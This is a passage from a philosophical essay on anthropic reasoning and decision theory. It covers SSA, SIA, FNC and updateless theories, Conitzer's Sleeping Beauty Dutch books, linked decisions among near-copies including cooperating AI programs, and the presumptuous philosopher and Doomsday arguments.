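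Neal answers this by confining FNC to universes too small to be likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories, and he warns that fantastic assumptions in thought experiments can sometimes produce spurious conclusions. An ordinary person has so many memories that she is already at the bottom of the table before anyone asks her about the coin. This is a fair defence of FNC for cosmologists, but it is less useful to an agent in the incubator, whose problem is that she may have an exact duplicate. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* also finds that FNC works well in small finite cases but runs into trouble in a large enough multiverse. If every hypothesis makes it nearly certain that someone has the agent's memories, she can't use that person's existence to tell which hypothesis is true.

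Neal also tests reference classes by imagining pairs of companions who share all their information and ought to agree. Suppose one theory predicts 10 gardeners and 10 cooks, and an equally plausible rival predicts 10 gardeners and 100 cooks. Each gardener lives with one cook, and any remaining cooks live alone. A gardener who uses SSA and counts only gardeners was certain to have a companion on either theory, so she gives the two theories even odds. Her companion, who counts only cooks, had a 1 in 10 chance of living with a gardener on the second theory, so she favours the first by 10 to 1.

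If both companions count all the gardeners and cooks, each favours the first theory by 5.5 to 1. If each counts only people with exactly her own evidence, they agree on even odds, because both theories predict somebody in her position. So averaging over everybody who shares the rule passes Neal's test, and so does averaging over exact duplicates. The companions disagree when each counts the people of her own trade, a class between these two. That is awkward for anyone who wants to link agents by similarity, since a standard of similarity usually picks out a class between the two as well.

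### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer's Dutch book concerns agents whose evidence differs but is symmetric. In his variant, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One coin flip determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is *not* grey. If she accepts everything, she loses 2 in all four equally likely cases:

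| Monday, Tuesday | First bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

She takes the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. When she wakes in a white room, she can rule out only the last row. The other three rows each contain one white room, so halfers and thirders can agree that each of the three has a probability of 1/3. Under CDT, the waking bet is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, so she refuses it.

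An evidential Beauty reasons that a white room and a black one differ only in colour, so if she accepts the bet in the white room, she almost certainly accepts it in the black room too. The bet therefore seems to be worth (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4. She accepts it in both rooms, although the expected value of this policy beforehand is −3.

Conitzer attributes the mistake to biased selection. Accepting in a black room costs her money only if Tuesday's room is grey, and she has ruled that case out by seeing white walls. So she counts the winning black-room bets toward the value of her present choice and leaves out the losing ones. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks, so she can know the whole scheme and still accept the bets.

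Beauty could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that a brain scan could show Beauty that colour has no influence on how she decides. Conitzer notes that 99% confidence in the link is enough, but a lower probability would also do. If the choices match with probability r, accepting is worth 6(2r − 1) − 2 more than refusing, so she falls for the scheme whenever r is above 2/3.

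Memory loss isn't essential either. In another version, two women with a joint account wake in separate rooms, one always in white rooms and the other always in black ones. If both are evidential reasoners and psychological twins, they lose in the same way. Their loss is harder to excuse than that of the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who want different things, because the women want exactly the same thing.

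Halfers often use evidential reasoning to escape the older Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, argues that CDT doesn't suit the Sleeping Beauty problem and that an evidential Beauty expects her other self to choose as she does. This works when the two wakings feel the same, but in Conitzer's case, where the rooms have colours, she may again be open to a Dutch book.

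It is less of a threat to UDT. An updateless planner uses the prior to choose an act for white rooms and an act for black rooms together, so she never drops the last row. She expects to lose 3 if she accepts in both, so she refuses, even if she is certain that the two choices match. The problem comes from combining a link that covers both colours with evidence that covers only one.

The case is also a problem for Armstrong's natural class. Suppose Beauty estimates the probability that Tuesday's room isn't grey, and her white-room and black-room estimates always match. There are two linked estimates if the room isn't grey and one if it is. If she averages over all the linked estimates, each possibility keeps its prior weight and her best estimate is 1/2, but halfers and thirders agree that the answer is 2/3.

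That number works well for an evidential bettor. At odds of 1/2, the linked bets are worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so she refuses them. But it is hard to defend as a belief about where she is, because she reaches it by giving weight to a case in which nobody sees a white room. Conitzer considers a reference class that includes white and black rooms but excludes grey ones, and objects that this class seems to depend on which bets the bookmaker offers. An agent who follows Armstrong can say that the class depends on which answers match, but she would still have to explain why seeing the colour of her walls doesn't change her estimate.

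### The same procedure

Under FDT, two agents are linked if their choices come from the same procedure, so a defender of the theory has to say what counts as the same procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that this links too many agents, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends some act is supposing something about every follower of FDT who has ever faced the problem.

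His example is a woman deciding whether to have a child. She is sure having one would make her life miserable, but she values even a miserable existence highly. She has reason to think her father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT advised against having children, she might never have been born, so FDT advises her to have a child.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the link must be. Suppose her life is worth 100 to her without a child, 60 with one, and 0 if she never exists. Suppose also that her father's choice matches hers with probability r, and that otherwise she exists whatever she chooses. Not having a child is then worth 100(1 − r) on average, so FDT favours having one when r is above 0.4. A causal agent who already exists ignores her father's choice and has no child, which gives her the life worth 100.

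A commenter replied that if the link is certain, the father must have faced the same problem about *his* father, and so on back. Some ancestor must have had no such reason to have children and would not have had any, so nobody could be in the woman's position. If the link is only probable, the commenter argued, FDT at least makes it more likely that she exists. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probable version, and that he saw no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

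Another reply, missing from the exchange, is that the daughter and her father are not computing the same thing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the output depends on the agent's beliefs, graph and observations, and the two differ in all three. Read strictly, the formula does not link them, and the example fails. But a strict reading would not link twins who remember different breakfasts either, and FDT is meant to cover them. A looser reading needs a standard for which differences matter, and neither side supplies one.

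Suppose FDT gives different answers to problems P and Q. Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines a different answer to P may hold the answer to Q fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation. Conitzer's rooms show why it is hard to give one answer for every case. When Beauty imagines choosing differently in the white room, she should imagine the same change in the black room, because the rooms differ only in paint, but she should not imagine changing every other choice she will ever make.

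Defenders of FDT can reply that two agents need to share only the part of their thinking that settles the problem. Two people who would never draw the same picture may still reason through a simple dilemma in the same few steps, so they can be linked in the dilemma but not in the drawing. On this view, agents don't have to be perfect duplicates to be linked. But an agent can't use a single class of linked agents for all her estimates, because its members may change from one question to the next.

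Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses this act in this problem. She then doesn't have to imagine that a false piece of mathematics is true. Her father's choice also seems to stay fixed under this supposition, since it didn't depend on what kind of person she would become. It is less clear that her twin's choice would change with hers, because the twin's character is a fact about the twin, not about her.

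He also points out that agents can cooperate without any link if they care about each other. A causal agent who cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent, because her silence shortens the clone's sentence. Caring about each other wouldn't help two agents who are naming estimates, since neither one's number affects the other's penalty.

### Near-copies and long chains

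In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue that near-copies will be common among AI systems, because people routinely copy software and may send similar programs to act for them. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An evidential agent whose opponent makes the same choice as her with probability r expects 3r from cooperating and 4 − 3r from defecting, so she cooperates if r is above 2/3. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the threshold was 0.5005. How similar two agents must be for an evidential agent to cooperate therefore depends on the payoffs.

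Players who can read each other's code can test precisely whether their programs are the same. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. But Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this fragile, because a single difference in the code makes both programs defect. Two charities with different aims, for example, are unlikely to run identical programs.

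They describe a sturdier program, from earlier work by Oesterheld, that cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, which takes about 100 runs on average. Every layer then copies that cooperation. Against this program, a player whose program always defects would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. Nobody has to decide whether the two programs are "the same", because each responds to what the other does.

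However, the players choose these programs in advance, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this leaves open how an agent should reason for itself. They report that agents trained with one common learning method behave more like causal reasoners, while agents trained with others behave more like evidential ones. So training two agents alike doesn't guarantee that either will use their similarity when making decisions.

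The link between two agents' estimates can be a matter of degree. Suppose that when an agent in the incubator raises her number slightly, the other agent's number rises by a fraction c of that amount, and that both start from the same number. If she adds the scores, the tails world gets a weight of 1 + c and the heads world gets a weight of 1, so her best estimate of tails is (1 + c)/(2 + c). This is 2/3 if the other agent is an exact copy, 3/5 if the other agent's number moves half as far as hers, and 1/2 if it doesn't move. Cooper and colleagues use strength of influence in a similar way when they assign credences to a causal agent.

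An averager has no such smooth path, because she must also decide whether the other agent's score belongs in the average. Suppose the coin makes one agent on heads, and on tails it makes her and 999 people who move only a hundredth as far as she does. All of them start from the same number. Her best estimates of tails are:

| How she treats the 999 | Best estimate of tails |
|---|---|
| Adds their scores to hers | 0.92 |
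| Leaves them out of the average | 0.50 |
| Includes them in the average | 0.01 |

If any resemblance is enough to link estimates, Armstrong's class includes all 999, and the averager is nearly certain of heads. If she requires a strong resemblance, her credence in heads stays at 1/2. She has to choose how much resemblance to require, which is much like choosing a reference class in SSA.

She might try to avoid the line by joining people in chains. She is very like her neighbour, who is very like the next person, and so on to people quite unlike her. The chain causes trouble only if she treats "linked" as a yes-or-no relation that passes from each person to the next, because everybody then falls into one class. The influence itself fades along the chain. If each person moves 99% as far as the one before, the hundred-and-first moves about 37% as far as she does, and the five-hundred-and-first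 moves less than 1% as far.

Linking agents by common descent leads to the same difficulty. Under this rule, two agents share a policy if they descend from a common earlier self, which works well for the incubator with an earlier Beauty. But a possible person could start out in Alice's state of mind, forget everything and later arrive in Bob's. She shares an earlier state with each of them, so she links Alice to Bob, even though those two have never had a thought in common. An updateless agent takes account of possibilities that never happen, so even a very small chance of such a person would be enough to link them. Alice could require that a common origin be certain, but then she would not be linked to someone who is 99% likely to share her origin.

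## Whether the best-scoring estimate is a belief, and whether to add or average

Once an agent has settled which estimates are linked to hers and whether to add or average the scores, she can work out the best number to name. But naming a number is an act, and a critic can agree that it is the best act while denying that she should use that number as her expectation about what she will see when somebody shows her the coin.

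### The lucky coin

A commenter on *Anthropics and Fermi* made this objection by suggesting that Armstrong take a penny from his wallet, assume that it favours heads by 99 to 1, and spend a day offering people bets on that basis. He would pay up to 99 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, so he would lose about £49 on a hundred tickets at that price. The commenter concludes that "probability" covers both the 99 to 1 odds that guide Armstrong's decisions and the even split of heads and tails that he sees whatever he decides. In the commenter's view, Armstrong has explained how the first behaves when there are copies, but has shown nothing about the second.

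Armstrong replied that the example starts from a broken prior, which distorts beliefs as much as decisions. Someone who is certain of the bias won't change his mind after any run of tosses, but he will learn from them if he spreads his probability over many possible biases. Suppose he starts as though he had already seen 99 heads and one tail, which also gives the next toss a 0.99 chance of heads. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, his probability for heads is 599/1,100, or about 0.54, and his bets improve too. An agent who picks estimates for their scores learns in the same way.

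This reply works for a penny because each toss leaves one person with one record, but a machine that makes copies can leave several people with different records. Armstrong holds that the expectation of an event isn't well defined across duplicates, and that priors, utilities and a decision theory can solve every problem without it. The commenter replied that they can't solve the problems people care about. Most human values seem to concern which experiences happen and in what proportions. If those proportions come from a way of making decisions, it is unclear what the decisions are meant to achieve.

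Armstrong asked whether the commenter would value the same experience in two duplicates as two experiences, as one, or as something in between. The commenter was undecided but willing to learn the answer. If someone remembered being copied many times, and the frequencies in those memories matched SIA to the tenth decimal place, the commenter would take that as a reason to value copies as SIA suggests.

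### Learning from remembered copyings

The commenter developed the idea in *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, using a game without memory loss. In each round, an event with odds of 1 to N turns the player into N² copies. Otherwise she stays one person. With N = 10, the event has probability 1/11 and results in 100 people. Beforehand, she chooses whether everyone who exists after the round gets a dollar if the event happens or a dollar if it doesn't.

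An agent who adds up the winnings expects about $9.09 from betting on the event and $0.91 from betting against it, so she bets on it. An agent who averages the winnings expects about $0.09 and $0.91, so she bets against it. Everyone who exists at the end of a round keeps her memories and plays the next round.

Suppose a player starts out sure of SSA but finds, round after round, that the event has happened. The chance of this in each round was 1/11 under SSA and 10/11 under SIA. Each round with the event favours SIA by 10 to 1, and each round without it favours SSA by 10 to 1. If she had started undecided between the two, five rounds with the event and three without would leave her favouring SIA by 100 to 1.

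An updateless agent doesn't revise beliefs, so the commenter builds the indecision into her values. She weights each person's winnings half by SIA and half by SSA. Before the first round, the two bets are equally good. If the event then happens, her branch carries 10/11 of the SIA weight and 1/11 of the SSA weight. In the second round, betting on the event is worth

1/2 × (10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11) = 101/242,

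and betting against it is worth 20/242. If the event didn't happen in the first round, the two values change places. Her values are the same throughout, but her second choice affects only her own successors, and her history determines which view gives them most of their weight. She therefore acts as though she were learning.

However, an agent who simply adds always bets on the event, and one who simply averages always bets against it, whatever they remember. They are like the man who is certain about his lucky coin, because memories can change an agent's mind only if she started out undecided.

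The memories are probably not neutral evidence either. Suppose 1,100 people play one round and the event happens to 100 of them. Afterwards, 10,000 people remember the event and 1,000 remember that nothing happened. About 91% of the people at the end have evidence for SIA, but about 91% of the original players (1,000 of 1,100) have a single successor, whose memories favour SSA. A reply under the post accepts this pattern, in which most agents come to believe SIA while most descendants of most original agents come to believe SSA.

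An outsider could predict both percentages before the game, and they would be the same whichever view was right. The memories favour SIA only if the player reasons as though somebody had picked her by SIA's method or SSA's, and whether she should is the point in dispute. The commenter concedes that an agnostic cannot tell what the agent is learning.

A comment on *Anthropic probabilities*, a later post by Armstrong, defends such evidence by comparing it with the evidence for gravity, which also settles the question only for people who share enough of one's memories. But people whose records contradict gravity should be rare however one counts. In the copying game, the records that are rare when one counts people are common when one counts original players, and vice versa.

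Dai described a case where remembered frequencies are a bad guide to action. In each round, a machine makes two copies of a man labelled A, and labels them B and C. All three guess whether they are A, without seeing their labels. For each correct guess, another copy of the guesser eats a cake. The machine then deletes everyone except A, who plays again. After ten rounds, the survivor remembers that he was A every time. But if everybody guesses "not A", the copies eat 20 cakes, compared with 10 if everybody guesses "A".

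Dai's opponent replied that deleting observers to change the frequency is cheating, and that counting everyone who learned a label gives A a share of 1/3. That seems reasonable, but this correction requires first deciding whom to count.

Another commenter doubted that the half-and-half agent shows anything special about learning, since the right values can imitate almost any pattern of updating. Suppose ten coin flips each create copies on tails. An agent might value money that her copies receive after heads, tails, heads, but not money they receive after the fourth flip, whichever way it falls. Her bets would then look like those of someone who updates inconsistently. The agent in the copying game looks like a good Bayesian because the commenter gave her values that produce this behaviour.

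### One experiment and several questions

Armstrong once held that anthropic probabilities did not exist and that ADT was the only way to proceed. He changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities* and now thinks there are several well-posed questions with different correct answers.

In his example, a universe is equally likely to be small, with one copy of the agent, or large, with N copies. Each copy observes a sequence of random bits, then the universe ends and the process starts again. After enough repetitions, the agent's questions have frequencies as answers. With N = 4, a thousand repetitions produce about 500 copies in small universes and 2,000 in large ones.

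| Question | Answer if N = 4 | Matching view |
|---|---|---|
| What proportion of my versions are in large universes? | 4/5 | SIA |
| What proportion of universes with a version of me are large? | 1/2 | SSA |
| What proportion of universes with an exact copy of me are large? | Rises from 1/2 towards 4/5 | FNC |

The last answer changes as the agent sees more bits, just as the FNC estimate changed with the dust on the wall. It is 15/23, or about 0.65, after one bit and about 0.73 after two. If she instead asks what proportion of her exact *copies* are in large universes, the answer is 4/5 however many bits she has seen.

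Armstrong finds a fault in each of the three questions in the table. The SSA question requires her to say who counts as a version of her. The answer to the FNC question changes predictably as she sees more bits. The answer to the SIA question can also change over time if the number of identical copies changes at different rates in the two universes. He thinks people keep arguing about anthropic probability because no simple, stable question matches their intuitive idea of it.

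He earlier took ADT's single answer as evidence that decisions were real and anthropic probabilities weren't. He now says that a decision theory determines which question matters for the agent's aims. An average utilitarian does best by working out which universe she is in, and a total utilitarian by working out where most of the copies are.

The lucky-coin critic wanted an account of observed frequencies, and Armstrong's example gives several. But the agent is only one of the people in the experiment, and she could know every proportion in the table and still wonder how surprised to be if she opens her door and finds a small universe. Armstrong can reply that "how surprised" has no single meaning until she says what she is counting. Someone who thinks her surprise already has a correct level will feel that he hasn't answered her question.

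### Keeping beliefs beside updateless choice

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, keeps the theory of belief separate from decision theory. He prefers SIA to SSA, though he grants that SIA has serious problems. He suggests that an agent who worries about acting against the policy she would have chosen beforehand should adopt an updateless decision theory but keep asking what is true.

A person's bets don't always reveal her beliefs in ordinary life either. Suppose an agent has eaten a sandwich and knows that somebody tossed a fair coin to decide whether to poison it. She may refuse a bet that wins her $100 if it was poisoned and loses her $100 if not, because money is worth little to her if she is about to die. Her refusal doesn't show that she doubts the coin was fair. Likewise, an agent in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can take only one box without persuading herself that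 she can't see into the other. Carlsmith thinks a halfer who demands better odds because her copy is also betting can still be 1/2 confident of heads when she leaves her room.

Some arguments about what Beauty should believe rely on her evidence and make no use of payoffs. Suppose she wakes on both days whichever way the coin falls. She should give each combination of day and result a credence of 1/4. If she then learns that the combination isn't Tuesday and heads, three equally likely cases remain, and her credence in heads is 1/3. Carlsmith finds this argument compelling. A halfer can reply that in the original problem Beauty never wakes on Tuesday after heads, so she has no such case to rule out.

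Carlsmith also asks how an agent could choose a policy without credences. The agent needs a prior, and even the point of view from which she chooses may raise questions about who she is. Someone who wonders whether the universe contains a vast number of her copies usually wants to know about the universe, not which commitment would have been wise.

If an agent believes in SIA but acts as an updateless planner with an SSA prior, it is hard to see what her belief contributes. Carl Shulman raised this difficulty with Carlsmith, comparing her to someone who calls himself a Democrat but opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith answers that people with other values and decision theories still need to know what to believe, and that he doesn't want to assume a whole ethical outlook before asking about evidence. His answer justifies keeping the question of belief open, but it doesn't show that the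 updateless agent herself needs to settle it.

She may need one if she cares about being right. When she opens the door, she will feel slightly pleased or disappointed, and so will her copy. If she wants to spare them both disappointment, even her expectation becomes a linked choice with two results on tails. Carlsmith concedes this might be so. Kierland and Monton would call her concern for the other copy ethical and say it should not affect what she believes.

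### False beliefs that pay

Conitzer gives an example against the view that a correct belief is simply one that leads to good results. If that view were right, experiments with payoffs could settle the matter. In his game, there is no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of earlier wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times.

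Suppose she follows CDT and believes she makes the same choice at both other wakings. If both of those choices are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her total from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, Beauty plays the same game. On tails, she also wakes three times, but earns $100 each time she presses Left. Because she wakes three times either way, halfers and thirders can agree that her credence in heads should be 0.99. With that credence, she presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly gave tails 0.99, she would press Left and average $201. She earns more with the false belief because it keeps her from following the reasoning that leads her to press Right.

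The example is less decisive if she can randomize. In the game without the coin, pressing Right about 15% of the time pays nearly $221 on average, and a causal agent who expects to follow that plan has no reason to change it. But always pressing Right is stable too, so she could still hold a true belief and get the worse result.

Conitzer also does not think that the success of causal thirders in additive games settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should maximize her expected payoff according to her present beliefs and need not care about the ex ante average.

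He suggests looking at a "myopic" Beauty, who gets chocolate immediately after each choice and cares about nothing earlier or later. Her choices should show what she believes, since she has no reason to consider any other waking. But he doubts that such a restricted case can teach much. If a myopic halfer and a myopic thirder choose differently, we have to total the chocolate over wakings or average it within each run to say which did better, and Beauty cares about neither figure.

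A general question in epistemic decision theory is whether an agent should choose credences for their consequences, when accuracy is the only consequence that matters. The philosopher Hilary Greaves tests the idea with an example in which a woman called Emily can see a child on the lawn. Suppose ten other children nearby can read her mind, and are more likely to come out if she doubts that the first child is there. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain of the child she sees, and all of them will come out if she is certain that the lawn is empty.

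Under Brier's rule, an honest Emily has no error about the first child and expects an error of 0.25 about each of the other ten, or 2.5 in all. If she denies what she sees, she has an error of 1 about the first child but can be certain, and right, about the others, for a total of 1. Most people would consider this trade irrational, though some philosophers would accept it. CDT doesn't rule it out, because her belief affects what the children do. Greaves found that a causal version of the theory handles most of her puzzles well, but that no version fits ordinary judgement in all of them. She takes this as a sign that rational belief isn't a matter of good consequences, even when accuracy is the only consequence that counts. Other philosophers blame the scoring and argue that a proper measure of inaccuracy would make Emily's trade a bad one.

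An agent in the incubator faces no such temptation, since her estimate can't change how the coin fell. But if she is a causal agent who counts only her own penalty, the score doesn't help her choose a credence, because she reports the one she already has. The score gives her a new answer only if she treats the copies' estimates as linked, and then she needs a reason either to add the copies' penalties or to average them.

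### What could decide between adding and averaging

Dai thinks the choice between adding and averaging copies' errors is a question of values. He holds that UDT generally converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical ones. Two agents can agree about the coin, the rooms and every copy's estimate, yet disagree about whether two copies' errors are twice as bad as one. No further fact about the experiment would show that either agent was mistaken, and disagreements about values often have this form. Dai doesn't claim this makes the choice easy, since his own intuitions about it conflict.

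Sometimes an agent's goal settles the matter. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. Suppose that at each waking she stakes a fraction f of her money on tails at even odds. On heads her wealth shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, and on tails it grows by (1 + f)². She should maximize the expected logarithm,

0.5 × log(1 − f) + 0.5 × 2 log(1 + f),

which is highest at f = 1/3. A gambler with a single bet and a 2/3 chance of winning would stake the same fraction. Beauty counts the tails bet twice because both wagers multiply the same money. According to *Sleeping Kelly*, this goal keeps her betting strategy consistent before and after she wakes, and protects her from Dutch books.

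Someone who only wants to know how the coin fell has no such goal. The lucky-coin commenter also has a fair objection to Dai's answer. If people value experiences partly by the share of what happens that those experiences make up, they need a way to measure that share before they can apply those values.

Averaging would have a basis outside ethics if duplication resembled chance. In *Duplication versus probability*, Armstrong argues that it does not. A messenger with an urgent dispatch falls into a hole and finds a lever that will create a duplicate of him outside. He could instead break the lever open and use its wiring as a rope, with a 50% chance of climbing out. If the message matters most, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate is certain to deliver it. If having a copy in each place were the same as having a 50% chance of being in each, the two options would be equally good.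 Armstrong grants that the options might be equally good for someone who cares only about where *he* ends up.

A commenter gave the best argument for the comparison. Suppose a machine duplicates everybody a hundred times, each time putting one copy in a white room and the other in a black one. About 96% of the resulting people will remember between 40 and 60 white rooms, much as if they had tossed a fair coin. They seem to have the same reason as a gambler to assign a probability of 1/2 to the next room being white.

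But adders and averagers agree about that case, because the number of people doesn't depend on any coin. They disagree only when one world contains more copies than another, and a record of even splits can't show how to compare those worlds. The analogy is also hard to apply when copying happens in stages. In Armstrong's example, the lever creates one duplicate outside the hole and then, five seconds later, a million. If everybody's eyes are shut, the share of people in the hole falls from a half to about one in a million, although nobody has observed anything new. Someone who likens duplication to chance has to say whether the later copies share only the first duplicate's half or also reduce the messenger's.

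Armstrong's conclusion also gave him a problem with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Each branch has a "measure", and experience fits the assumption that this measure works as a probability. If duplication isn't chance, he sees no reason why the measure should work as a probability, and he says this puzzle moved him away from the interpretation. The commenter replied that copies in separate branches may differ in this respect from copies within one universe.

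The remaining answer is that nothing decides whether to add or average. Armstrong wrote in 2018 that neither way of combining scores is better, since both correct an agent's estimates by what she observes. Every test so far supports this view, because each needed a choice of what to count before it could give a result. The scoring rule also allows options besides adding and averaging. If the agent thinks two copies' errors are √2 times as bad as one copy's, her best estimate of the probability of tails is about 0.59.

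Still, adding is more stable than averaging, because neither outsiders nor coloured pyjamas change an adder's estimate. That gives even an agent with nothing at stake some reason to add. But she then has to accept very confident answers when one world contains many more copies than another.

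## What the views imply for large universes, human survival and alien life

Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment as an objection to SIA. It shows how extreme an adder's confidence can get. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that they find equally plausible. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers under the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion under the second. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one out. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory has a trillion times as many observers and is therefore about a trillion times as likely to be true.

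### Betting on a large universe

SIA supports the philosopher only if the second theory also predicts more people in her own situation. As Armstrong points out, if each universe contains exactly one such philosopher, she is a trillion times as likely to exist in the large universe, but an observer there is a trillion times less likely to be her. The two factors cancel, and SIA gives even odds. So suppose instead that the small universe contains one philosopher and the large one contains N exact copies of her, where N is a trillion. (Armstrong's own figures make the ratio a trillion trillion, but the reasoning is the same.)

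Each philosopher can pay £x for a ticket worth £1 if the universe is large. Under ADT she gives each universe its prior of 1/2 and assumes that all the copies buy or none do. The most she should pay depends on what she values:

| Whose gains she counts | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, added together | 0.5N(1 − x) − 0.5x | N/(N + 1), almost £1 |
| Her own, if psychologically selfish | 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x | £1/2 |
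| Her own, if physically selfish | 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x/N | N/(N + 1), almost £1 |

The philosopher in the first row bets at odds of a trillion to one because a trillion tickets pay out if she is right, and only one loses if she is wrong. The psychologically selfish philosopher knows that the other copies will buy tickets too, but she doesn't care about their profits, so she bets at even odds.

Armstrong concludes that a selfish philosopher sees no paradox. He doesn't mention the third row here, although his paper distinguishes the two kinds of selfishness. If each of the N bodies was equally likely to be the only one in the small universe, a loss there has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling on the body a physically selfish philosopher cares about. She therefore pays as much as the altruist.

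The altruist has a good defence, which is to agree with the physicists that the theories are equally likely and say that she is betting on behalf of a trillion people. Armstrong says this is no stranger than other cases where an agent maximizes expected utility with huge stakes and tiny probabilities, but many people already find those cases strange. Suppose the experiment, which gives the wrong answer one time in a million, points to the small universe. In the large universe, about a million copies would see that misleading result, so the altruist still bets on the large universe at odds of a million to one.

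The physically selfish philosopher can't justify her bet by anyone else's winnings. She bets because the small universe would almost certainly not have contained her, which is very close to the SIA argument that Bostrom meant to discredit. Under ADT she still makes the bet, and the only difference is that it doesn't count as a belief.

If altruists and psychologically selfish philosophers live in the same universe, their different preferences keep their decisions from being linked, so an altruist counts only the tickets that other altruists buy.

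Some people accept the philosopher's conclusion as a belief. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, defends SIA and argues that we should consider accepting it. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the same reasoning to the real question of whether life can travel between stars. It argues that universes where this is possible contain a billion times as many civilizations, so we probably live in one. Even someone who began with odds of a thousand to one against such travel would end up favouring it by about a million to one. Tomasik argues on practical grounds that an altruist should act as if the universe is very large, even if she doesn't think a large universe is more likely, because she and her copies could do more good in one.

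### The Doomsday argument

Averaging can make a philosopher just as presumptuous in the opposite direction. If she knows her birth rank and averages over everybody, she favours the *small* universe by a trillion to one. The Doomsday argument applies this reasoning to the human race. If humanity has a long future, nearly everyone will be born later than us. An SSA reasoner who counts all humans would find it surprising to be born so early, so she raises her probability that humanity will end soon.

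In a simple version of the doomsday argument, 90% of all humans are among the last 90% to be born, so there is a 90% chance that we are among them. There is therefore a 90% chance that the total number of humans ever born will be less than ten times the number born so far. In his 2021 post, Armstrong replies that this confuses two questions. He imagines a machine that makes 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with equal chances, and puts them in numbered rooms. In every world that has people, 90% are among the last 90%. But someone in room 100 can rule out the worlds with 0 and 10 people. She is among the last 90% if there are 100 people but not if there are 1,000, and Armstrong gives each of these possibilities a probability of 1/2.

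He compares this with a gambler who repeatedly stakes all her coins, each time with a 90% chance of multiplying them by ten and a 10% chance of losing them all. When she finally loses, 90% of all the coins she ever won are lost the first time she stakes them, even though each stake had only a 10% chance of failing.

This answers the simple version, but a careful SSA reasoner doesn't confuse the questions, and she still disagrees with Armstrong after taking her room number into account. Room 100 holds one of the 100 people in the smaller world and one of the 1,000 in the larger, so she favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. Under SIA, the larger world's tenfold population exactly cancels this shift, which is why SIA reasoners reject the Doomsday argument.

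### Two coupons on human survival

Armstrong's 2017 paper presents the argument as a choice. Suppose an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival and bring the total number of people who ever live to Ω. Without X, the total would be a smaller number, ω. A second event, Y, also has probability p but is unrelated to X. An agent can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens.

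An agent who averages welfare over everyone who ever lives values the coupons as follows:

- The coupon on X is worth p/Ω, because the population is Ω whenever it pays.
- The coupon on Y is worth p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω], because it can pay out whether the population is large or small.

Let p be 1/2, and let the final population be 1,000 with X and 100 without it. The survival coupon is then worth 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 to her, and the coupon on Y is worth 0.5 × (0.0005 + 0.005) = 0.00275. She prefers the coupon on Y, and the survival coupon would have to pay £5.50 to match it. If the final population with X were a million, the survival coupon would have to pay about £5,000.

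The agent who averages welfare thinks X and Y are equally likely, even though she acts as if she expects humanity to die out. She avoids the survival coupon because £1 raises average welfare less in a world with more people. An agent who adds up welfare values both coupons at 50 pence. Armstrong therefore calls the preference a quirk of averaging and concludes that people have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

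Someone who believes the Doomsday argument needn't accept this. Suppose she knows that she is the 60th person born. Under SSA, she gives survival a probability of

(1/1,000) / (1/1,000 + 1/100) = 1/11.

She still gives Y a probability of 1/2. If she cares only about her own money, the coupon on Y is worth 5.5 times as much to her as the one on X, the same ratio that the averaging agent reached. Armstrong has shown that a person could choose like a believer without expecting doom, but he hasn't shown that the believer is wrong to expect it.

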